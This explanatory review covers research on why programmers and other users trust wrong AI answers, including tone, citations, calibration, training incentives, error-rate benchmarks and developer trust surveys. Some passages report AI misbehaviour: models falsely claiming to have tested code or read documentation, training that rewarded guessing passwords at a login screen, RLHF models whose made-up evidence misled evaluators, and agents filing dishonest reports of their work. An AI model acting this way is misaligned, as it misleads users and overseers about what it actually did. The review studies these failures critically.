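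Steyvers and colleagues did this with statements such as "I am sure", which had a strong effect. But such a statement is a claim about how reliable the answer is, so readers can reasonably take it into account. It differs from the general air of assurance people mean when they say a model "sounds" right.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing tone. The researchers gave each of 800 people one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They then varied only the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "obvious" in another.

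| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, but they did not agree with the verdict more or trust the system more. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But the percentages of people reporting errors seem to include those who read sound reasoning, because they average 46%, well below the 58% who reported an error in the flawed versions. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, and these averages don't show how many real faults people missed because of the confident wording.

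If the researchers had asked only about trust, they would have found no effect of confident wording. This is a reason to be careful with what people say about their own trust, including when they explain in interviews why they believed something.

Extra confidence does not always make an answer more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied detail and confidence separately in an experiment with 304 people. Participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident ones also shifted people's ratings, but were less likely to make them switch sides. People may find an adviser who admits a little doubt more believable than one who admits none. The detailed responses had more facts, statistics and citations,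 so the study can't show which of these mattered.

A confident tone probably helps make wrong answers convincing, but the experiments don't show that it is enough to explain why people believe them. None of the experiments tested tone on technical answers. A direct test would give programmers the same wrong answer in different tones and lengths, and let them run the code.

In the experiment on moral scenarios, some errors were also much harder to notice than others, whatever the tone. When their version contained a contradiction, 69% of people reported an error, compared with 66% for an invented detail and only 39% for a missing step. When there was no error, 16% still reported one. To notice something missing, a reader has to know that it should be there. This could be a particular problem with technical answers that leave out warnings, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

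### Citations that don't support the answer

A citation can raise readers' trust in an answer even when they don't check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five, taken either from a web search on the answer or from other participants' unrelated questions.

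Citations raised people's trust in an answer by about 0.39 points, but by only about 0.13 if they were unrelated to the answer. Both gains are small next to the 7.73 rating people gave answers without citations. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. When people checked an unrelated citation, they trusted the answer no more than if it had no citations.

Each citation appeared as a small number beside the answer, and readers had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations, so they usually couldn't tell whether the source was relevant. The study shows that irrelevant citations can raise trust slightly, but because it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it doesn't show that they make people accept more errors.

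Users of *Search Arena* (2025), a platform where people compare two answers from models that search the web, favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the text had no significant effect on users' preferences.

Some readers are more discerning. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. They also favoured longer answers less strongly than Search Arena's users did (0.14 against 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which also compared research answers, found that people were less likely to choose an answer whose in-text citations did not match its reference list. Readers can see such a mismatch without opening any source, which may be why they noticed it.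 These results are only indirect evidence about trust, because people can like an answer without believing it.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park measured whether people used answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers contained no expression of doubt, participants adopted 63% of those with a matching source and 60% of those with an unrelated one. The study had six participants, so this is only a hint that people may ignore whether a source fits.

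In everyday chats, models mention evidence far more often than they link to it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real conversations and found that 31.9% of answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation appealed to research, experts or another outside authority. Only 1.33% included a written web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, and phrases such as "according to the documentation" are sometimes accurate, but without a link readers have to find the source themselves.

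### Expertise and the cost of checking

Most people in Steyvers and colleagues' study didn't know enough about the subject to check the model's answers against their own knowledge. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, they gave their own, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers, but it didn't improve their own answers, because they didn't know what to put instead.

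There was no good evidence that people who thought they knew more about a topic were better at judging GPT-3.5's answers. Their discrimination score was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others. This is consistent with the result for the 12 programmers, but in both studies people rated their own knowledge, and few were real experts.

People who lack the knowledge can look things up or run the code, but this takes time. Ten of the 12 programmers said they looked for errors by reading the answer and judging whether its reasoning made sense. This method is quick, but a well-written wrong answer is likely to pass. Seven also searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation. When asked what would help, participants suggested links to official documentation and a way to run the code inside the answer.

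Making answers easier to check may not be enough. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people could see where a citation led just by moving the mouse, but for nine answers in ten they didn't, probably because they saw no reason to. People who did check a citation trusted the answer less, but it isn't clear whether they had doubts before checking or because of what they found.

Another easy way to check an answer is to ask the model itself. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers in their sample that made a checkable claim or recommendation, though they could not see searches or tests outside the chat. In technical-help conversations, uncertain wording was associated more with questions such as "Are you sure?" than with outright disagreement. But the reply to that question comes from the same model, so it is not independent evidence.

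### False beliefs about what the tool did

A programmer may trust an answer because they believe the model looked up the documentation or tested the code, which is a better reason than the answer's style, but sometimes the model did neither. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues searched 11,429 conversations about Python for signs of such misunderstandings in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025). The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 on a free chat service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but could not open web pages or run programs.

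The researchers found 450 conversations in which a user asked for something that the service couldn't do. In 221, the user seemed to expect it to read a web page or another online source, such as a library's documentation. In 84, the user asked it to run code or report the result of running it. Some of these users may have been testing the service, so the counts are of possible misconceptions. The counts also can't be used to estimate how common these beliefs are, because the researchers read only the conversations that an automatic filter had picked out.

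The replies often did little to correct the user. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit refusal in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The figure was 25.3% for requests that needed web access and 35.7% for requests to run code. When one user asked the model to look at a documentation page, it replied with "key points" from the page, but they described a different method. When another asked it to test some code if it could, it claimed to have tested the code on another website.

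A wrong guess can be hard to recognise even after the code fails. One user gave the model a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The model wrote code for columns named `Month`, `Day` and `Hour`, but the file had a single column for the date and time. When the user reported the error, the reply was to make sure those columns existed in the dataset, with no mention that the names were guesses.

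These expectations seem to last longer when the failure is hard to see. Of the users who expected web access, 18% did so in more than one conversation (the researchers identified users by internet address, which is imperfect). None of the 62 who asked for an image or other non-text output did so again in another conversation. The model explicitly refused in 62.9% of those cases, and a missing picture is obvious even without a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people learn from failures they can see, but point out that people who didn't get their picture may have stopped using the service.

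Some people probably accepted a wrong answer because they thought the model had checked it, since a claim to have tested the code is a direct reason not to test it again. The study did not measure trust, so it doesn't show how many did. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so users are more often right to expect that an answer has been checked. But these features vary between products and settings, and an answer written from memory can look just like one based on the documentation.

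## Why do models state wrong answers with confidence, and how often now?

Language models state wrong answers with confidence largely because their training has rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance, and convincing answers over correct ones. They do it much less than they used to. In November 2025, the best models gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones on a hard test of factual knowledge. A year later, the top scorer gave six to seven right answers for every wrong one.

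### Facts that follow no pattern

Some mistakes originate in pretraining, the first stage of training, before models are rewarded for their answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training document is true.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Take an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and sort them by the probability that the model assigns to each. Then, roughly:

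$$\text{share of false statements when writing} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{share of mistakes when sorting}$$

A model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly would therefore write something false about 20% of the time or more. This holds when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, as they usually are after pretraining.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training documents appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

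Like a person's birthday, the options of a little-used library are hard to guess. The invented `punctuation_pattern` is as sensible a name as the real `token_pattern`, so a model can't tell from the names which one exists. This may be why GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on Stack Overflow questions that few people had viewed.

Other mistakes come from a lack of skill, and better models fix those. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, could.

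A chat assistant still doesn't have to make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Developers could teach models when to decline during the training that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

### A guess scores better than "I don't know"

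Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right. Its expected score from guessing is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Guessing raises the expected score unless the guess is certain to be wrong. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

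Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points. Guessing has an expected score of $p - (1-p)k$, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen level of confidence $t$, the grader can set the penalty at

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For example, if a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.2 and should answer.

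Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to real software pass a set of tests. The tenth could give partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show how each model would score per 100 questions with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

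| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when only correct answers are counted, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24%.

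This comparison shows that ordinary grading can hide a large difference in reliability. It doesn't show that grading caused the difference, because the two models differ in many ways. OpenAI acknowledges that tests don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that developers try to do well on them and so build models that guess.

There is more direct evidence that training can reward guessing, though it concerns agents' actions rather than factual answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards), a small fraction of the training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded attempts to guess common passwords such as "admin123". When Anthropic built separate tasks with the same obstacle, every Claude model it tested tried every time to guess the password or find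 another way in. Saying "I can't log in" is like answering "I don't know" to a factual question, and the training tasks rewarded the model for guessing instead.

Some graders now penalise wrong answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods, the company scores factual questions by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. With this one-point penalty, answering is still worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A programmer about to build something on the answer would probably want a higher threshold.

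### Training on answers that people approve of

Developers also train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters favour long, confident answers, as many readers do, the assistant can get better ratings without being right more often.

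*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on programs written by a small coding model. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it and write tests. The extra training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs that students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

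The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed all of the student's tests. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so students had to rely more on running them.

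The programming result shows what happens when training rewards code for passing a weak check, rather than for human ratings. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this stand-in because a pilot study had shown that people often judged programs by running a few simple tests.

The other half of the study used human judgments, and the effect was somewhat larger. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Training the model on judgments of similar answers raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training it on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, raised the share from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model made up evidence both before and after training,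 but people found the made-up evidence more convincing after training. In one case, an evaluator cited the trained model's made-up statistics as a reason to agree with its wrong answer.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than further training itself. This is encouraging for code, because developers can reward a model for passing thorough tests it hasn't seen. But those tests don't check the explanation that comes with the code.

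The models in this experiment had 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. Later research has mostly studied the models' confidence instead of how often people approve wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes two such studies from 2025. Leng and colleagues found that models that predict human ratings often score confident answers higher, whether or not those answers are correct. Xiao and colleagues found that training on preferences can concentrate a model's probability on one answer at the expense of others that might be right.

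Models may become overconfident even without human raters. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues, which found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while models trained to maximise a reward become overconfident.

### How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how training after the first stage affects calibration by giving multiple-choice exam questions to six downloadable models, in versions from before and after this training. Further training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, but they also raised calibration error by about 16 points. For the larger of the two Qwen3 models, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.14. Because the comparison covers all of this later training, it can't show how much of the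 increase in calibration error came from human ratings.

The same researchers found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of four possible answers, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested all four answers to each question, so three quarters were wrong. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. This is a reason to discount a model's reply when a user asks it "Are you sure?"

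*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their answers but were right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely with difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they were right 58.6% of the time. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

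Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and then to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This varied the difficulty without changing the type of question, and the researchers could check the probabilities against official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident.

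People show the same pattern, and part of the explanation is statistical. If confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, it will change too little as questions get harder or easier. A model's confidence is therefore likely to be most inflated on hard questions, where readers most need an independent check.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions. The five in the study had an average stated confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the six ordinary chat models. The best models on this task were almost perfectly calibrated on average, so overconfidence isn't inevitable in language models.

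A model can be well calibrated on average without being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Michael and colleagues found that more confident answers were more often right, but they combined results from many models and questions. Some of that relationship could come from differences between models, which don't help someone who uses only one.

Lee tested whether confidence tracked correctness within single models. Six models each saw three short answers to an exam question about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to whether a match was correct or higher when the match was wrong. When the models saw the texts without any context, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%.

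This is weak evidence about technical answers. Lee used only three texts and chose them because the teenager's was the most formal, which made a particular mistake likely. But the results do show that comparing confidence between models can be misleading, since the least accurate model was the most confident.

### Error rates in late 2026

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of how well models recall facts in six broad fields, including software engineering. Models gain a point for each right answer, lose one for each wrong answer, and get zero for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

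Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 40, mainly because it got more answers right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis later scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, at 67. The rise from 44 to 67 understates the improvement, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

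The company publishes each model's accuracy and either its score or the share of its misses that were wrong answers. The remaining figures in the table, which covers three versions of Fable, are calculated from these.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder test) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

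(Fable 5 scores 43 here and not 40 because the table uses the later figures that the company published alongside those for Fable 5.1.)

When Fable 5.2 did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, rather than no definite answer. Its overall error rate fell mainly because it could answer more questions correctly. Of its definite answers, 87% were right, which is very good for questions chosen to be difficult, but someone who needs to be 90% sure would still have to check them.

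A newer model can give more wrong answers than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than earlier Claude models and got more of them right than Fable 5, but it also gave more wrong answers, and the two effects cancelled out. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 also declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and wrong answers, for about the same net score. The score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so similar increases in right and wrong answers leave it about the same, even though a reader who accepts every answer will accept more errors.

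When two versions of Google's Gemini 4 failed to get a question right, they gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise declined or got it partly right. So they were wrong on at most about 4% of all the questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. But they also scored below 67, so they failed to give a fully right answer to about a third of the questions or more. A programmer could reasonably prefer either model, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

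A model can have a low rate of wrong answers and still know little. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, earlier had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI explains how this can happen using a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline to answer, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

Error rates are lower on everyday questions. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports OpenAI's results on thousands of prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access found at least one major error in 7.3% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. Only 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but an answer usually contains many claims. All three models are now several versions behind OpenAI's latest.

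Models have improved a lot since 2023, when 52% of GPT-3.5's answers to programming questions in one test contained an error. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with a current model, so it is unclear exactly how much models have improved on technical questions. But the strongest models can now answer most hard factual questions correctly, and some usually decline to answer when they can't.

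### Where errors remain

Obscure software is still a likely source of mistakes, because a rarely used option may appear only once or never in a model's training data. Artificial Analysis publishes results by programming language, but only relative to other models, so they don't measure how often a model is wrong about an unpopular language. The best available figure is still Dasu and colleagues' 61% for large models asked about plausible but nonexistent packages and features.

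Software updates can make any model's answers outdated, however accurately it recalls its training data. The training data for Claude Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, and Anthropic released the model in September. If a library renamed a function in July, the model could get the new name only from a search or from documentation the user supplied. If it answers from memory, it may confidently give the old name, which was correct until July.

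When an agent works on a long task, the user often reads only its final report, which can be false. Anthropic measured how often this happened during training with an automatic classifier that flagged only clear contradictions between what a model reported and what it had done. On tasks that several models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1, or about one in 550. Less clear cases would add to these figures.

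Other tests have produced much higher rates. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's earlier system card by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports a test in which 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In Anthropic's training data, the classifier flagged Sonnet 4.6 only 0.46% of the time. The two measures probably differ in what they count as dishonest and in how strongly the task encourages misreporting, so neither gives the rate a user should expect. But both show a large improvement in newer models.

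## Has trust in model answers fallen since 2023?

Programmers reported less trust in AI tools in 2025 than in 2023 or 2024, even though models were making fewer mistakes. It is unclear whether trust has recovered since, because the largest survey changed its question in 2026. Meanwhile, far more programmers use the tools, and frequent users of coding agents are more likely to let them act without asking first.

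### The Stack Overflow surveys

Stack Overflow surveys programmers every year and has asked about AI tools since 2023. The table combines results from its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), a later comparison in its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and its announcements for each year. The 2023 trust figure comes from Digitalisation World's *Gap between AI use and trust in its output continues to widen* (2024), according to which trust was one point higher in 2024 than in 2023.

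| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Not comparable |
| Use them or plan to | 70% | 76% | 84% | Not comparable |
| Favourable towards them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% | Not comparable |

Trust barely moved between 2023 and 2024, then fell by 10 points in a year. Distrust rose from 31% to 46%, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). It rose by more than trust fell because fewer people were undecided. About 27% neither trusted nor distrusted AI tools in 2024, compared with about 21% in 2025. (In its later comparison, Stack Overflow says the neutral option was new in 2025, which would make the two years hard to compare, but the 2024 results already include it.)

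Some reports put trust in 2025 at 29%, not 33%, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both figures without explaining the difference. The 29% comes from Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reports a fall "from 40% in previous years". That 40% appears to include the 40.3% of respondents who chose "somewhat trust" in 2024 but leave out the 2.7% who chose "highly trust". If the 29% also leaves out the "highly trust" group, the two figures for 2025 agree. That group was about 3% in 2025, and subtracting it from 33% leaves roughly 30%, which is within rounding of 29%. The 33% is therefore the figure comparable with the 43% for 2024.

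The fall may still look larger than it was, because the two surveys may have asked different groups. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question and about 37,600 said they were using AI tools, so it seems that only users were asked. If everyone was asked in 2025, that year's figure includes people who avoid AI tools, often perhaps because they don't trust them. In the extreme case, where no non-user trusted AI, trust among users would have been about 42% in 2025 and would hardly have changed. The difference in who was asked is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but it could explain a sizeable part of it.

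Stack Overflow attributes the fall to bad experiences. The most common frustration, named by 45% of respondents, was answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. This is plausible, since wrong answers that look right at first waste the most time. But these complaints come from a single year, so they don't show that almost-right answers had become more common or more annoying since 2024.

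### The new question in 2026

In 2026, Stack Overflow stopped asking how much people trust the accuracy of AI tools and asked when they trust the output. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives 14,304 answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
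| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The results don't support Stack Overflow's claim of "a huge increase from 31% last year" in trust in AI output. Its new figure, 87% of respondents with some trust, is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it". The 31% matches neither of the published figures for 2025, and the new options would have produced a much higher total even if nobody had changed their mind. A programmer who thinks AI tools are often wrong and tests everything the tools write might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, the best match is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which counts as trust.

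The new question is arguably better than the old one, because trust in an answer should depend on the task and on how easy the answer is to check. Only 6.6% of respondents trust AI for many tasks including important decisions, so few programmers report unconditional trust. But programmers who say they trust answers they can easily verify may not verify them. Readers in Ding and colleagues' study rarely checked citations, even though checking was easy.

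Programmers' general attitude to AI tools is easier to track than their trust. The favourable share has hardly moved since 2025, but the extremes have grown, and most of this change would not show in an average. The share of respondents who were very favourable rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2026, while the unfavourable share rose from 6.4% to 21.5%.

### Who answers the survey

The Stack Overflow survey is voluntary, and most respondents are regular visitors to the site. In 2025, 82% visited at least several times a month. Programmers who now take all their questions to a chatbot are probably less likely to see the survey, so respondents may be more sceptical of model answers than programmers in general. The number of respondents also fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026.

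Trust also varies by country. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. The overall figure could therefore move by a few points if the mix of countries changed, even if opinions within each country stayed the same.

Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in trust in AI. It sells its archive of answers to AI developers and advertises the data as a way to improve that trust. Its chief executive presented the 2025 fall in trust as a reason to rely on knowledge that people have checked.

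Independent evidence gives some support for the level of distrust, but not for the trend. Solidity's 2025 developer survey covered 1,095 people who use Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software. Of these, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% said they distrusted the output, almost the same as Stack Overflow's 46%.

### How researchers check code

If programmers had become as wary as the 2025 survey suggests, we might expect them to check AI-written code thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) draws on 527 written accounts from researchers who write code, mostly at American universities. Each researcher described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. They wrote in July and August 2025, just as Stack Overflow was announcing the record low in trust.

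The table lists the more common checks, along with two that software companies use routinely. The percentages are shares of the 506 accounts clear enough to classify, and an account could mention several checks.

| How they checked | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart that the code produced | 16.2% |
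| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

Few of these researchers described accepting code without checking it, but their checks could miss errors. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but a program that merges two datasets wrongly can still run and produce a believable table. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that involve only the user and the tool from those that bring in something independent. Based on their counts, at most a fifth of the accounts mentioned a reference, a known result, a hand calculation, another person or a second AI tool.

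How much this matters depends on the task. More than half of the people who made charts checked the results by looking at them, which is enough if they only wanted thicker lines. People who used the tool for mathematical work were more careful, and 34 of 59 described more than one kind of check. People who were fixing errors were the most likely to rely only on running the code (31 of 88). Often they just wanted to know whether the error message had gone away, but a bad fix can remove the message without correcting the fault.

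Some respondents admitted that checking was the first thing they skipped when they were busy. One said that as the work became longer and more complicated, they read the code less and more often just ran it to see what happened.

More experienced programmers didn't report doing more checks or different ones. They were more confident in doing the task alone, but their confidence in the tool was no higher. People with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more tended to do the reverse. A beginner who disagrees with a model therefore has two reasons to give way, since they think the tool is good and that they are worse than it.

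The respondents also rated how confident they were in judging the tool's output. These ratings had no detectable relation to the checks they described, but rose with confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust may partly replace checking, but point out that short written accounts are a crude measure. People may leave out checks they made or, to appear careful, mention checks they didn't make. The respondents were also mostly using chatbots, not agents that can run and test their own code.

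### Individual changes in trust

Surveys that question different people each year can't show whether anyone changed their mind. For *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, three times: before a lecture on GitHub Copilot, after it, and after a ten-day project. During the lecture, the instructor deliberately showed some of Copilot's mistakes. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

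| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

After the project, the class was split almost evenly between students who trusted Copilot more and students who trusted it less. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen after the lecture, 14 said that it fell after the project. The most common reason for gaining trust was that Copilot had written correct code. Those who lost trust most often mentioned incorrect code or the need for a competent programmer to do what Copilot couldn't. The students had all worked on the same task with the same tool, so a few days of good or bad luck with its answers may have been enough to cause the difference.

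Average scores changed much less. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.15 on a five-point scale over the whole study, and neither step was statistically significant. The item closest to blind trust was about believing the output even without knowing for certain that it was correct. Students' agreement with it rose from 2.42 to 2.55, so on average they still disagreed. However, their rating of Copilot's output compared with a competent person's rose from 2.73 to 3.14.

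Shah and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't check each student's trust against how often Copilot was right for that student. Their results show that experience changes trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate.

### Letting agents act without asking

Coding agents record what people do, which is better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can approve everything in advance. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

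Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people are comfortable giving it more freedom. Its figures also don't show that interruptions catch errors. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped it because they had what they needed. The figures also can't separate learning from selection, because people who found the agent unreliable may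 have left long before their 750th session.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, shows people stepping in at similar rates. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. They were far more likely to object afterward, and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. This was true even of people who left all the coding to the agent. So users weren't passive, but they could only object to problems they noticed.

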